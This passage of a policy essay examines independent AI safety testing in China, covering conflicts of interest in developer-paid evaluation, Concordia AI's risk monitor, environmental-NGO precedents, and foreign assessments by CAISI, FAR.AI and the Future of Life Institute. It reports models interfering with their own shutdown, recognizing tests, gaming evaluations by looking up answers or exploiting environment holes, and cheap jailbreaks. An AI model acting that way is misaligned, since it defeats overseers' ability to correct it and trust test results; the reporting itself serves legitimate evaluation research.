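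A legal requirement could also create a market for tests that are easy to pass. The Taobao seller who offers a refund after a rejection has an incentive to get the filing approved, but not to look for problems the regulator might miss. For the same reason, a frontier test sold on those terms would be nearly worthless.

### When the developer pays

A developer that commissions a test can choose the evaluator, decide what to have tested and influence what the public learns. Even without bribes or threats, it can hire the evaluator known for being the most lenient, which gives the others a reason to be lenient too.

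DeepSeek gave up some of this power by letting Concordia AI publish without its approval. But DeepSeek still decided whether to commission a test, and it can choose someone else next time. In 2025, by contrast, DeepSeek reportedly evaluated frontier risks internally and did not publish the results, according to Chang and Hsiao in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. If developers publish only when they expect a tolerable result, published tests will make models look safer than they are, even if every evaluator is honest.

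Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. Several rules limit the damage. A listed company must have an audit every year, so it can't avoid bad news by canceling one. Accounting standards determine much of what the auditor checks, shareholders see the auditor's opinion, and regulators can punish an auditor who misses or hides a fraud. Audits still sometimes fail badly. In 2024 Chinese regulators fined PwC's mainland firm 441 million yuan and suspended it for six months over its audits of the property developer Evergrande.

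Paid frontier testing in China does not yet have any of these protections, or anything like accounting standards. Two honest evaluators could reasonably disagree about how to interpret a shutdown test when the model appears to detect that it is being tested.

Western evaluators have dealt with the conflict of interest mostly through their own policies. METR refuses developers' money and FAR.AI caps it. Both can do this because they have donors, which a Chinese startup probably wouldn't have. Other Western evaluators, such as Haize Labs and Patronus AI, sell testing commercially. Besides money, evaluators are constrained by limited access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that most third-party evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems.

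In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 now requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they have complied with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. This gives auditors steady work, and a developer can't skip the audit in a year when it has complied poorly, though it still chooses the auditor.

Some of the best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely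 to report a false pass, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the economists made these changes together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

China could copy much of this. Developers could pay into a common fund, and a neutral body could assign an evaluator to each major model before release. But a neutral body would be hard to find. CAICT and the national standards committee are the obvious candidates, but if they assigned the work, evaluators would depend less on developers and more on the state. An evaluator that embarrassed a national champion might stop receiving assignments.

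Other rules would need less from officials. Evaluators could publish the share of their income from each developer and announce every commission when they accept it, so the public would notice if a report never appeared. Contracts could give the developer a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to repair a dangerous fault before the evaluator published it. These rules would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator, but they would make the choice easier to see.

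For open-weight models, other groups can also repeat the measurements without permission, as the economists' checkers did in Gujarat. Fangcun's unpaid test of V4.1 Flash and Concordia AI's public risk monitor already do something similar. Such checks are cheap compared with building a model, and an evaluator who knows that others may repeat its work has a good reason to be honest. But these checks come too late to stop a release.

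## How much room Beijing leaves an independent group

In the autumn of 2026, Fangcun and Concordia AI each published tests in which a DeepSeek model interfered with its own shutdown, and neither group is known to have suffered for it. So Beijing doesn't always stop outsiders from testing a famous company's model and publishing unflattering results. The legal explanation could still be right if such work is allowed but dangerous, because a founder who expects trouble may choose another career even if none would have come.

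What Concordia AI, the best-known group, has published and what it has left alone are better evidence of how much room Beijing leaves than the number of independent groups. A country could have few such groups because officials quietly discourage them or because there are no donors. Chinese environmental groups provide a second, much longer record.

### Concordia AI's origins and size

Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI safety, according to SCAI. In his 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Tse said the excitement over AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, got him interested in AI governance. He became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on releasing GPT-2, an early language model that the company published in stages because it feared misuse. He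 then returned to Beijing and helped the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence write one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia around that time.

The group began as a consultancy called Concordia Consulting. Tse now calls it an "independent social enterprise" and says its mission has never changed. Its registered form is unconfirmed, but if it is a company, it has no official sponsor that could withdraw its support.

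It is a small organization, though its exact size is hard to establish. Five people, including Tse, signed the DeepSeek assessment. Two others write most of the newsletter, and Kwan Yee Ng runs the international work, so at least eight people worked there in 2026. It sells consulting and took a fee from DeepSeek, but no figure for its income seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek provided a small or large share of its revenue that year.

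Besides its work with companies and foreign experts, Concordia AI sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies, Tse told The Cognitive Revolution. When Labenz suggested FAR.AI as the nearest American equivalent, Tse agreed that the two had much in common but said Concordia AI was also heavily involved in national policy and standards. That involvement is probably part of why Concordia AI has been able to operate, and the best reason to doubt that other groups could copy its approach.

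### Describing China to foreigners

Concordia AI has published its *State of AI Safety in China* every year since 2023. The spring 2024 edition has 107 slides and covers diplomacy as well as research, including China's decision to sign the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risks from the first global AI safety summit in 2023. The 2025 edition identified around 31 Chinese groups that had published several safety papers, mostly in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. In one of the opinion surveys it reviewed, Chinese respondents thought that human-level AI might threaten humanity's existence but wanted people to build it anyway, because they considered the risks largely controllable.

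Concordia AI's reports are useful, and almost nobody else collects this information so regularly. As a result, much of what foreigners believe about Chinese safety research, including the monthly paper counts, comes from one small organization that would like the field to look healthy. There is no sign that Concordia AI inflates the numbers, but checking them would mean redoing most of the counting.

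Concordia AI's newsletter deals with official policy more directly, and occasionally points out what is missing. When the government published a white paper on arms control, *AI Safety in China #24* observed that the paper discussed AI and chemical weapons but left out AI's other weapons risks and its misuse in cyberattacks. Concordia AI's account of the 2025 World AI Conference called the details of China's proposed global AI organization "still vague" and said it was unclear how anyone would carry out the action plan released there. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* noted that the final rules on AI companions had softened several requirements from the draft.

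All of this is criticism, but an official could read it without taking offense. The newsletter says that a document omits something or that a rule has become weaker, but seldom that the ministry made a mistake. In September 2026 Concordia AI came closer to a sensitive question with an article headed "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Open-weight release is one of China's main advantages abroad, so asking this in public suggests that Beijing leaves a fair amount of room for discussion. According to its subtitle, though, the article is about how China weighs the risks and benefits, which is a safer subject than whether China has weighed them wrongly.

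### The risk monitor

Concordia AI's most ambitious project, and the one most like METR's work, is its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, a public website that runs the same tests on models from competing developers. No client chooses the models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which summarizes the first report, covers models from 15 developers in the third quarter of 2025. The risk areas covered are cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control.

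In each area, some tests measure what a model can do, such as find the error in a laboratory procedure, and others measure how safely it behaves, such as how often it refuses a harmful request. The tests produce a Capability Score and a Safety Score. A Risk Index reflects both, so a capable model with poor safeguards ranks as the most dangerous.

The platform also identifies the models on its "Risk Pareto Frontier", which are those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 40 for safety, while model B scores 70 and 50. B is off the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. Model C, with 60 and 30, is on the frontier with A because it is less safe than both A and B. Most of the models on the real frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They were much more capable than other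 models and about equally safe.

The first report found that risk had risen over the previous year in all four areas, by 17% in chemistry, 31% in cyberattacks, 38% in biology and 50% in loss of control. These figures track the highest Risk Index that any model had reached so far, so they can't show a decline. A 50% rise in the index also doesn't mean that a disaster has become 50% more likely. The measure is still defensible, because one dangerous model is enough to cause harm even if the average model is improving.

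The individual tests are easier to interpret. On a test of finding and exploiting software weaknesses, the best score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year. Four models did better than human experts at troubleshooting biological protocols. Safeguards were much weaker. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Another test used 31 ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and a fifth of the models scored below 60 out of 100.

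The report identified models by name and rated American ones the safest. This bears on the question of political room because a Beijing organization published it during a technological contest with the United States. The indices for DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models had risen and then fallen in three of the four areas. Tencent's Hunyuan models showed a steep rise in biological risk. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in every area, and were the only families that always scored above 80 against attempts to get around their safeguards.

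Concordia AI seems to have suffered no consequences for this. In May 2026 it published another quarterly report, stating in the headline that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. On July 19 it launched version 2.0 of the platform, which covers 47 models, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an event backed by the central government. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

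A severalfold rise is very different from the 17% to 50% in the first report. Models improved quickly in between, but a new version of a testing platform often brings harder tests or different scoring, and either could explain part of the jump. Joining the two sets of figures into one trend would therefore be unwise.

As in most testing of this kind, the models on the platform may also recognize that they are being tested, or cheat. In its work for DeepSeek, Concordia AI had to check the logs for signs that the model recognized a test, and found that it also sometimes looked up answers or exploited holes in the testing environment. The platform compares 47 models on public benchmarks, and checking all their logs for these problems is a lot of work for a small staff.

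### Five developers out of ten

Concordia AI has also reviewed the disclosures of ten Chinese developers and found that five had published safety evaluations. This is compatible with SemiAnalysis's finding that hardly any Chinese models had a matching public safety result, because Concordia AI counted companies and SemiAnalysis counted models. A company that published an evaluation of one model and released 90 others untested would still be among Concordia AI's five.

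Counting companies is gentler than grading them, and it is reasonable if the aim is to get the other five to start. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades attract more attention and make it clearer which companies are doing badly. Concordia AI doesn't give grades, and it may have reasons besides politics. It advises some of these companies and would like them to stay responsive. It may also prefer not to publicly fail a developer whose next model it will have to evaluate.

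### Meetings in Shanghai and San Francisco

Concordia AI holds its own safety forum at the World AI Conference. Premier Li Qiang opened the 2025 conference with a speech, and Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026. Speakers at Concordia AI's 2026 forum included Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They discussed open-weight models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

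Concordia AI has a regular place at an event that China's head of state attends, which few independent groups anywhere can say of their own head of state. This would be hard to explain if officials regarded Concordia AI as a nuisance.

The group has similar standing abroad. Tse spoke at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Concordia AI reports that he called there for international "redlines" and agreement among countries on how to test for the biggest risks. Ng helped write the interim version of Bengio's report, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) again lists her among its contributors. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*, she also manages the group's part in Track II dialogues, unofficial talks between experts from countries whose governments may find it hard to speak frankly. She previously worked at Peking University with Wang Jisi, one of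 China's best-known scholars of US-China relations.

In October 2026, Tse and Ng visited the United States. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) relays a Politico report that they briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. They also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

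Tse and Ng said that in these meetings they had discussed whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of increasingly powerful AI. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. China's foreign ministry had dismissed the idea of a slowdown only a month earlier. Concordia AI still discussed it with OpenAI and then talked to a reporter about it, when a more cautious organization might have dropped the topic.

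A less generous reading is that officials tolerate Concordia AI's foreign work because it is useful to them. The September summit had made the subject respectable again, and Beijing gains when someone knowledgeable and fluent in English explains to American engineers that China takes safety seriously. If this reading is right, officials' tolerance of Concordia AI is a poor guide to how they would treat a group whose work was accurate but not useful to them.

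### What protects it, and what it avoids

Concordia AI's official connections are documented, including the framework it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tse's advisory role at the World AI Conference. Its technical style is also easy to see. That these connections and this style protect the group is an inference. No official has said so publicly, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the group without them.

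Official connections plausibly protect a group. An official who receives a complaint about Concordia AI can see that a state laboratory has put its name beside the group's, and can ignore the complaint at little risk. Benchmark scores also help, because a company that dislikes its score has to dispute the test, and a scientific dispute is less dangerous to everyone than a political one. But Fangcun, which has far fewer official connections, published its DeepSeek results without visible trouble, so a group might not need connections at all for a purely technical test.

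Concordia AI's public work includes no petitions, protests or campaigns against a Chinese law, and no demand that Beijing stop a particular project. But in a *Time* article headed "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.", Tse pressed the American government to change its behavior. In Seoul, he appealed to all countries at once.

Some of this may be self-censorship. Tse could also believe what he writes, since China did have rules on testing AI services before release when the US government had nothing comparable. He may also think that a private word in a standards committee achieves more than a public complaint, in which case he would behave the same way in a freer country. Outsiders have no good way to tell these motives apart. But the most established independent group in the country has criticized companies by name and has not publicly opposed a central policy, and a new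 founder would probably conclude that criticizing companies is safer.

Concordia AI's survival is also weak evidence about other groups' chances. Tse had good contacts before the organization was well known, and he started when few officials had an opinion about AI safety. A 26-year-old starting later without such contacts might get a different reception.

### How environmental groups name polluters

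Environmental groups have been working in China since the 1990s, so they provide many more cases to examine. The most relevant is the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a Beijing nonprofit founded in 2006 by Ma Jun, a former journalist. It publishes pollution records under the names of the companies responsible, which is close to what a critical AI evaluator would want to do.

IPE starts with records the state has already released. Local environmental bureaus publish notices when they penalize factories, but these used to be scattered across hundreds of websites. IPE collects the notices and puts them on a searchable map. It then looks for factories that supply well-known brands and asks the brands what they intend to do. A factory that wants IPE to clear its record has to explain publicly what it has fixed and, in serious cases, accept an audit that environmental groups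 observe.

Apple was the most famous target. In 2011 IPE and several partner groups published two reports on pollution by Apple's suspected suppliers, the second of which listed 27 with environmental problems. Apple at first refused to discuss its suppliers, but it met with the groups after the second report and later let them observe factory audits. IPE had no power to punish anyone, but it could embarrass a company whose customers cared about pollution, and that company could threaten to move its orders to other suppliers.

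In 2014 the environment ministry began requiring about 15,000 large polluters to publish their emissions in real time, and IPE put the readings into a phone app. Residents could then see when a nearby factory was breaking the limit and complain to the local bureau with evidence.

Officials in Beijing had good reason to allow this, because local governments often protect polluters that provide jobs and taxes. An outside group that exposes those polluters does some of the central government's inspection work for free. In an experiment published in 2019, Sarah Anderson and three other political scientists worked with IPE to rate 25 randomly chosen cities on whether they released the pollution information that national rules required. The rated cities complied better than similar unrated cities. Evidence that independent monitoring makes local officials follow central rules is probably the strongest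 argument a Chinese nonprofit could make for being allowed to operate.

IPE relies heavily on official data, so a factory that no bureau has caught may look clean. Its method also works best on exporters, since a cement plant that sells to local builders has no foreign brand to pressure it.

### Taking polluters to court

Some environmental groups can also sue on the public's behalf. Under the Environmental Protection Law in force since 2015, a group qualifies if it has registered with the civil affairs authorities at city level or above and has worked on environmental protection for at least five years without breaking the law. It may not profit from the case. A group registered as a company can't qualify.

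Friends of Nature, one of the country's oldest environmental groups, used this right in 2017 when it asked a court in Yunnan to stop a dam that would have flooded one of the last habitats of the green peafowl. The builder, a subsidiary of a large state-owned company, had already spent heavily. In 2020 the court ordered it to stop work until it had done a further environmental assessment, and a higher court upheld the order. So a nonprofit can halt a state company's project, at least when a rare species is at risk and the original assessment was poor.

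Court fees can also endanger an independent group, without any threat from officials. Friends of Nature and a second group sued three chemical companies over contaminated land beside a school in Changzhou, where many pupils had fallen ill. In 2017 the court rejected the suit and ordered the two groups to pay 1.89 million yuan in court fees, enough to close many small nonprofits. An appeal court canceled nearly all of the fee the next year and told the companies to apologize, but for almost two years the groups had to plan for possible ruin.

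### How the space narrowed

Environmental groups have much less room than in their best years, and not always because anyone disapproved of them. In 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary about smog that criticized state oil companies and weak enforcement. The new environment minister praised it, and well over 100 million people watched it. Censors removed it from Chinese websites about a week later, when its audience had grown but its content was much the same.

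Beijing then gave much of the groups' legal work to its own prosecutors, who began bringing environmental cases in a trial in 2015 and received permanent authority in 2017. In 2019, according to the Supreme People's Court, courts accepted 2,309 environmental public-interest cases from prosecutors and 179 from social organizations. The change probably helped protect rivers, but it also made the state less reliant on the groups. The state also let only prosecutors bring one important kind of case, public-interest suits against government agencies that fail to enforce the law.

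Access to information has also become less certain. Since 2021, the law on administrative penalties has required agencies to publish penalty decisions that have "a certain social impact", which leaves officials some choice about whether to publish others. In 2023, a revised Counter-Espionage Law extended the definition of spying to cover data related to national security and interests. Neither change was aimed mainly at environmental groups, but a group that depends on collecting data and sharing it with foreign partners now has to consider whether an official might someday deem that data sensitive.

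### Whether the comparison holds for AI

The comparison is encouraging because Beijing has for years tolerated criticism of companies by name on problems the central government had already declared serious. Premier Li Keqiang announced a "war on pollution" in 2014, and AI evaluators can similarly quote Xi's July 2026 call for better safeguards against loss of control. Concordia AI's monitor also has an advantage over IPE's map, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model, while sampling a chemical plant's drains requires access to the plant.

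The political incentives are less favorable for AI safety groups than for environmental ones. China has tens of thousands of polluting factories, so Beijing can sacrifice one to discipline the rest, but the country has perhaps a dozen leading AI developers. DeepSeek is a national symbol that officials can't easily replace. Its regulators are in the central government, so a group that exposes a failure of supervision embarrasses Beijing instead of a mayor. The argument that worked so well for IPE, that outsiders help the central government control the provinces, mostly doesn't apply to AI.

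China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more broadly pessimistic. It argues that the Communist Party sees AI as a source of national strength and keeps its own political goals central, which seriously constrains Chinese companies and scientists. On this view, foreigners who welcome shared concern about catastrophic risks should remember that the Party's idea of "safety" includes political control. Beijing could then welcome an evaluator's work on bioweapons but not its use of the same method to test how models handle political questions.

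That argument is right about the Party's priorities, but Chinese organizations have been less silent than it implies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fangcun and Concordia AI have all published embarrassing results about DeepSeek, even though the state treats AI as strategic. One explanation is that safety faults are themselves a strategic problem. A government that wants hospitals and power companies to use Chinese models has an interest in learning that the models can be tricked, preferably before an enemy does.

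It would also explain where the limit probably lies. A finding that a model has weak safeguards helps someone fix it, but a finding that China should stop releasing its best models openly, or should build them more slowly than America does, would challenge the strategy itself. The dam case suggests that even such a challenge is sometimes possible, but a statute gave Friends of Nature the right to sue, and no Chinese law gives an AI safety group a comparable right. The nearest model is discouraging, because the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits the bodies that may sue over the misuse of people's data to prosecutors, consumer organizations specified by law, and organizations chosen by the internet regulator.

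The record suggests that Beijing now leaves enough room for ten researchers to test models and publish the scores, especially if they avoid foreign money and keep to technical language. But they would depend on official tolerance, because they have no legally enforceable right to do this work. Such tolerance can end quickly, as it did for the documentary *Under the Dome*, which stayed online for only a week after a minister praised it. A donor who offered the group five years of salaries would have to accept that risk, as would anyone who left a university post to join.

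## Whether foreign assessors make up for missing domestic ones

Even if officials close a testing group in Beijing, one in California can still download a Chinese model and test it. American organizations do this fairly often, and others grade Chinese companies on what they publish. If foreign groups already do most of what a Chinese equivalent of METR would do, the lack of one matters less.

Foreign assessors make up for much of the missing domestic assessment of models that anyone can download. They have found much the same faults as Chinese testers, sometimes earlier. But they see very little of what happens inside the companies, and there is no clear case of a Chinese developer changing its conduct because of a foreign grade.

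### Grading the companies

The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies, three of them Chinese. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the usual American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a D- 0.7.

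Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, both a D-. DeepSeek scored 0.47, an F. Z.ai and DeepSeek had each received a D in the previous edition. Two companies from outside China, xAI and the French developer Mistral, also failed, and Anthropic came first with a C+.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | D- | B- |
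| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | D+ | B+ |

The reviewers objected mainly that none of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, which explains what dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and what it will do if it finds them. None had published a whistleblowing policy either. The reviewers found almost nothing to assess on tests for severe risks, and they called leaving the control of very advanced AI to government guidance "complete passivity". They gave Z.ai some credit for being more open than its Chinese peers and for preparing to handle incidents. Alibaba Cloud did better on safety benchmarks than the reviewers expected, but they also cited retaliation at the company against a whistleblower in a sexual assault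 case.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got their best grade for current harms, where they finished above Meta. That grade relies heavily on benchmarks of how models behave. They did worse where the reviewers needed documents from the companies themselves, so the overall grade partly reflects how little they disclosed. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice. But DeepSeek got only a D- for current harms, which is harder to attribute to poor disclosure.

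The index leaves out most of the industry, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun. The institute picks companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard. DeepSeek had no model near enough to the top in April, so the institute kept it only as an exception. A Chinese company whose models fall behind can therefore go ungraded, even if it has a very large number of users.

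Three companies are also a poor sample because Chinese models vary a good deal. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* describes tests from November 2025 by Holistic AI, which sells AI governance services. In those tests, MiniMax's M2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 did far worse.

### Testing the models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models directly. Its spring evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but not safeguards. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields, including mathematics and cyberattack skills, and chose them before it saw any results.

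To turn such scores into a single ranking, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, including older ones that took different tests. It reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance.

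This is how CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a lag of about two months. On three mathematics contests, V4 Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5, but on a programming test that CAISI keeps private it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. V4 Pro's training data may have included the public questions, but that can't fully explain the difference, because V4 Pro also did badly on a public test of hacking skill, with an estimated 32% against 71%. The mathematics contests may be too easy to separate strong models.

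CAISI also tested the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out on June 16. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and called its results on safeguards and security mixed. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting past its safeguards. But it refused none of the ten longer tasks that required it to develop a working software exploit. It answered sensitive biology questions more readily than the American models, though less readily than other Chinese ones.

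GLM-5.2 did well against instructions hidden in emails and documents, and none of 31 published attacks succeeded. It resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to each model better than other open-weight models did, but worse than the closed American ones. CAISI's results are more mixed than the headline of The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* suggests. The article puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leaders on capability but far behind on safety.

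FAR.AI focuses on safeguards. In its *Security Stress Test* of V4 Pro, a single attack worked unchanged on many harmful requests, so even an unskilled person could use it on a large scale.

It is hard to say how much worse that is than the American record. In July, FAR.AI began ranking models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the price at $58 for an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested, and at under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The testers found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. All four models are American. The leaderboard gives no such price for V4 Pro, and nothing published shows whether it would be easier to break than Grok.

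### The 857 releases

The most quoted figure on Chinese disclosure, SemiAnalysis's 3.6% of 857 model releases, covers only Chinese companies. China Economic Review lists the nine: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Because the count includes no American releases, it can't be used to show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones.

SemiAnalysis's 3.6% figure includes releases whose safety results appeared after launch. Only nine of the 31 releases with a matching result had one by launch. Thorbecke wrote that 3.6% of the releases were "accompanied" by a safety report from the developer, which suggests that more had one at launch than did. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the developer had disclosed something but not a result for that model.

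A review of AI agents provides some of the missing comparison. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of 30 agents had no published internal safety results. Only five of the 30 were Chinese, so at least 20 of the 25 non-Chinese agents also lacked these results, and poor disclosure is normal across the industry. Just one of the five Chinese agents had a published safety framework or compliance standard. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, and all four came from American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic or Google).

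### What a download doesn't reveal

Open weights give an outside tester more access than most people have to a closed American model. The tester can read the model's reasoning, repeat an experiment thousands of times, and retrain the model to see whether it still refuses the same requests.

A company that runs a chatbot usually adds filters that check what goes in and comes out, and a Chinese company has strong legal reasons to do so, but a downloaded model doesn't include these filters. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results. In CAISI's safeguard tests, the American models had their extra filters switched on, while the Chinese models had none. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a model to install, since anyone who runs GLM-5.2 privately gets it without filters, but it is a poor guide to what a user could extract from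 Z.ai's own chatbot.

When a developer keeps its best model closed, as Alibaba has begun to do, outsiders can only buy access and send the model questions. The company can also change the model or block the account.

Outsiders also cannot see what a company does before launch. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* pointed out that when DeepSeek released V3.2, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had tested the model for safety. DeepSeek may have run good tests and kept them private. Outsiders also cannot check the agents it uses internally, the security of its unreleased models, or whether anyone there has the authority to delay a launch. METR has examined internal models at four American companies. A Chinese developer would have to trust an American group a great deal to allow that access, and the group might get into trouble with the US government for showing a Chinese company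 its model's weaknesses. A domestic evaluator could ask for that kind of access without either problem.

Foreign assessors also have trouble testing models that can tell when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing a safety test to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one scenario was probably fictional. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* says Neo Research, a lab in Singapore, ran the tests, and reports a test-awareness score of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Chinese evaluators have the same difficulty, but someone with access to a developer's records could compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, which a foreigner with only the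 weights can't do.

### Filings and Chinese-language reports

A Chinese company might reasonably complain that foreign assessors grade it on the wrong documents. The internet regulator publishes lists of approved services but not the long safety assessments that companies file with it, so foreign assessors can't give companies credit for that work. They also miss most of what Chinese inspectors find. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that police inspections in 2026 found more than 200 AI services that had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements. The police named no companies, so nobody can use the results to grade a particular company.

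The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a guide to Chinese law and standards for each area, so that they wouldn't simply expect Chinese companies to behave like American ones. The reviewers seem to have used it, since they attributed much of the three companies' ratings to Chinese regulation, which probably raised the grades. In describing its methods, the institute says it followed the same search procedure for every company but doesn't specify which languages its staff searched in.

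Three of the 37 indicators favor Western companies. They are whether a company reports to a G7 process, although China is not in the G7; whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the institute, against developing superintelligence; and whether it answered the institute's survey. Changing these three indicators would not raise an F to a C.

The undercount is therefore real but probably modest for frontier risks. The filings deal mostly with political and social topics such as Taiwan, so a reviewer would learn little from them about bioweapons. Language barriers can't explain much of the undercount either. Concordia AI's staff read Chinese, and they still found that five of the ten developers they reviewed had published no safety evaluation. Concordia AI also took part in the review of 30 agents, so a lack of Chinese readers is unlikely to explain the Chinese agents' poor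 results.

### An American test of a rival's model

Even a careful test may convince nobody in China if the US government ran it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips and put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek that September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI. A Chinese official could find the measurements accurate and still conclude that their purpose was to win customers for American companies.

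Some Americans do want the tests for roughly that purpose. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to national security. Remler complains that by June the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late, and he wants future ones within 72 hours of a release. He also proposes a classified program of attacks on Chinese models. He sees China's registration rules as a means of political control, not as safety in the Western sense, so he would give companies much less credit for complying than the index's reviewers did.

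Coefficient Giving paid for Remler's report, which would make a grant from the same donor even more awkward for an evaluator in Beijing.

CAISI's own reports are more even-handed than the politics around them, and they include favorable findings that a body seeking only to frighten customers would have left out. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and found that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. Remler repeats a finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, but CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 show that this doesn't hold for every Chinese developer.

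Chinese researchers can also check some of the work, because they have the same weights and several of the benchmarks are public. Before relying on its own setup, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, and any laboratory could do the same. But CAISI keeps the programming test private so that developers can't train on the answers. The results that Chinese researchers can't verify therefore include the 44% on that test, which best supports the claim of an eight-month lag.

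The Future of Life Institute has a different credibility problem, because it campaigns for stricter rules and also grades the companies those rules would bind. One of its reviewers, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is Chinese, which makes its index harder to dismiss as an American exercise. But each reviewer's grades are confidential, so readers can't tell whether Zeng thought DeepSeek deserved an F, or whether he graded it in every area.

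### Where foreign and Chinese results agree

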